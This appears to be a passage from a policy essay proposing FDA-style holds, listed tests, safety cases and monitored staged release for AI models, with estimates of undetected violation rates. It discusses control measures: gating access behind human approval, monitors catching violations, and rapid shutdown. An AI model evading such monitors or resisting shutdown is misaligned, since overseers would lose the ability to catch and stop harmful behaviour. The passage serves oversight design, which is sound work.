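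Feakins and colleagues object to fixed standards for another reason, arguing that safety cases should adapt to the particular system and that turning them into rigid rules defeats their purpose. A developer might also run the listed tests and look no further. M3(R2) deals with a similar tension by allowing any alternative that satisfies the law. An AI list could likewise let developers submit a different test or a safety case in place of a listed test.

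A time limit alone would be a bad idea. If every hold expired after 90 days, a developer that expected an unfavourable test result could decline to run the test, wait out the hold and release the model with the danger still unmeasured. If the limit applied only where no listed test exists, refusing to run a listed test would not end the hold.

Staged release would make better use of those 90 days. The office could let 100 vetted customers use the model under monitoring, which would provide evidence from real tasks that simulations cannot. If the customers ran 20,000 tasks and the monitors found no serious violations, the true rate among similar tasks would probably be below 0.015 percent, assuming the monitors missed none. That is reassuring for a small release, but at a million tasks a day it could still mean 150 serious violations daily, or 300 if the monitors caught only half of them.

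FDA's system also works in stages. Phase 1 exists because animal studies cannot fully predict what will happen in people, and it would be absurd to hold a first human trial for lack of human data. Requiring proof of how a model behaves in real use before anyone may use it would be nearly as absurd. But a staged release would reveal little about misuse, because vetted customers are the people least likely to attempt it. It would also be too dangerous if a single failure could cause a catastrophe, and in that case the office would need its power to act on risk.

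A safety case could cover some of what remains. A developer unable to show that its model will always follow instructions might still show that the model cannot reach anything important without a person's approval, that monitors will catch most violations, and that staff can shut the model down within minutes. These claims are easier to test than the model's intentions. FDA has similar flexibility when it decides whether to lift a hold. The reviewer would need enough skill to spot a bad argument, which is a reason to require the written dissent.

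Under a rule like this, developers would benefit if some tests were never invented, because a gap that no test can fill would delay release by 90 days at most. The office could offset this by requiring a developer that benefits from the time limit to help develop the missing test by contributing staff, computing power and access to its models. Anthropic made a voluntary commitment of this kind in June to end the dispute over Fable 5. Once researchers had an accepted test, the office would add it to the list, and the next developer to omit it would face a hold without a time limit.
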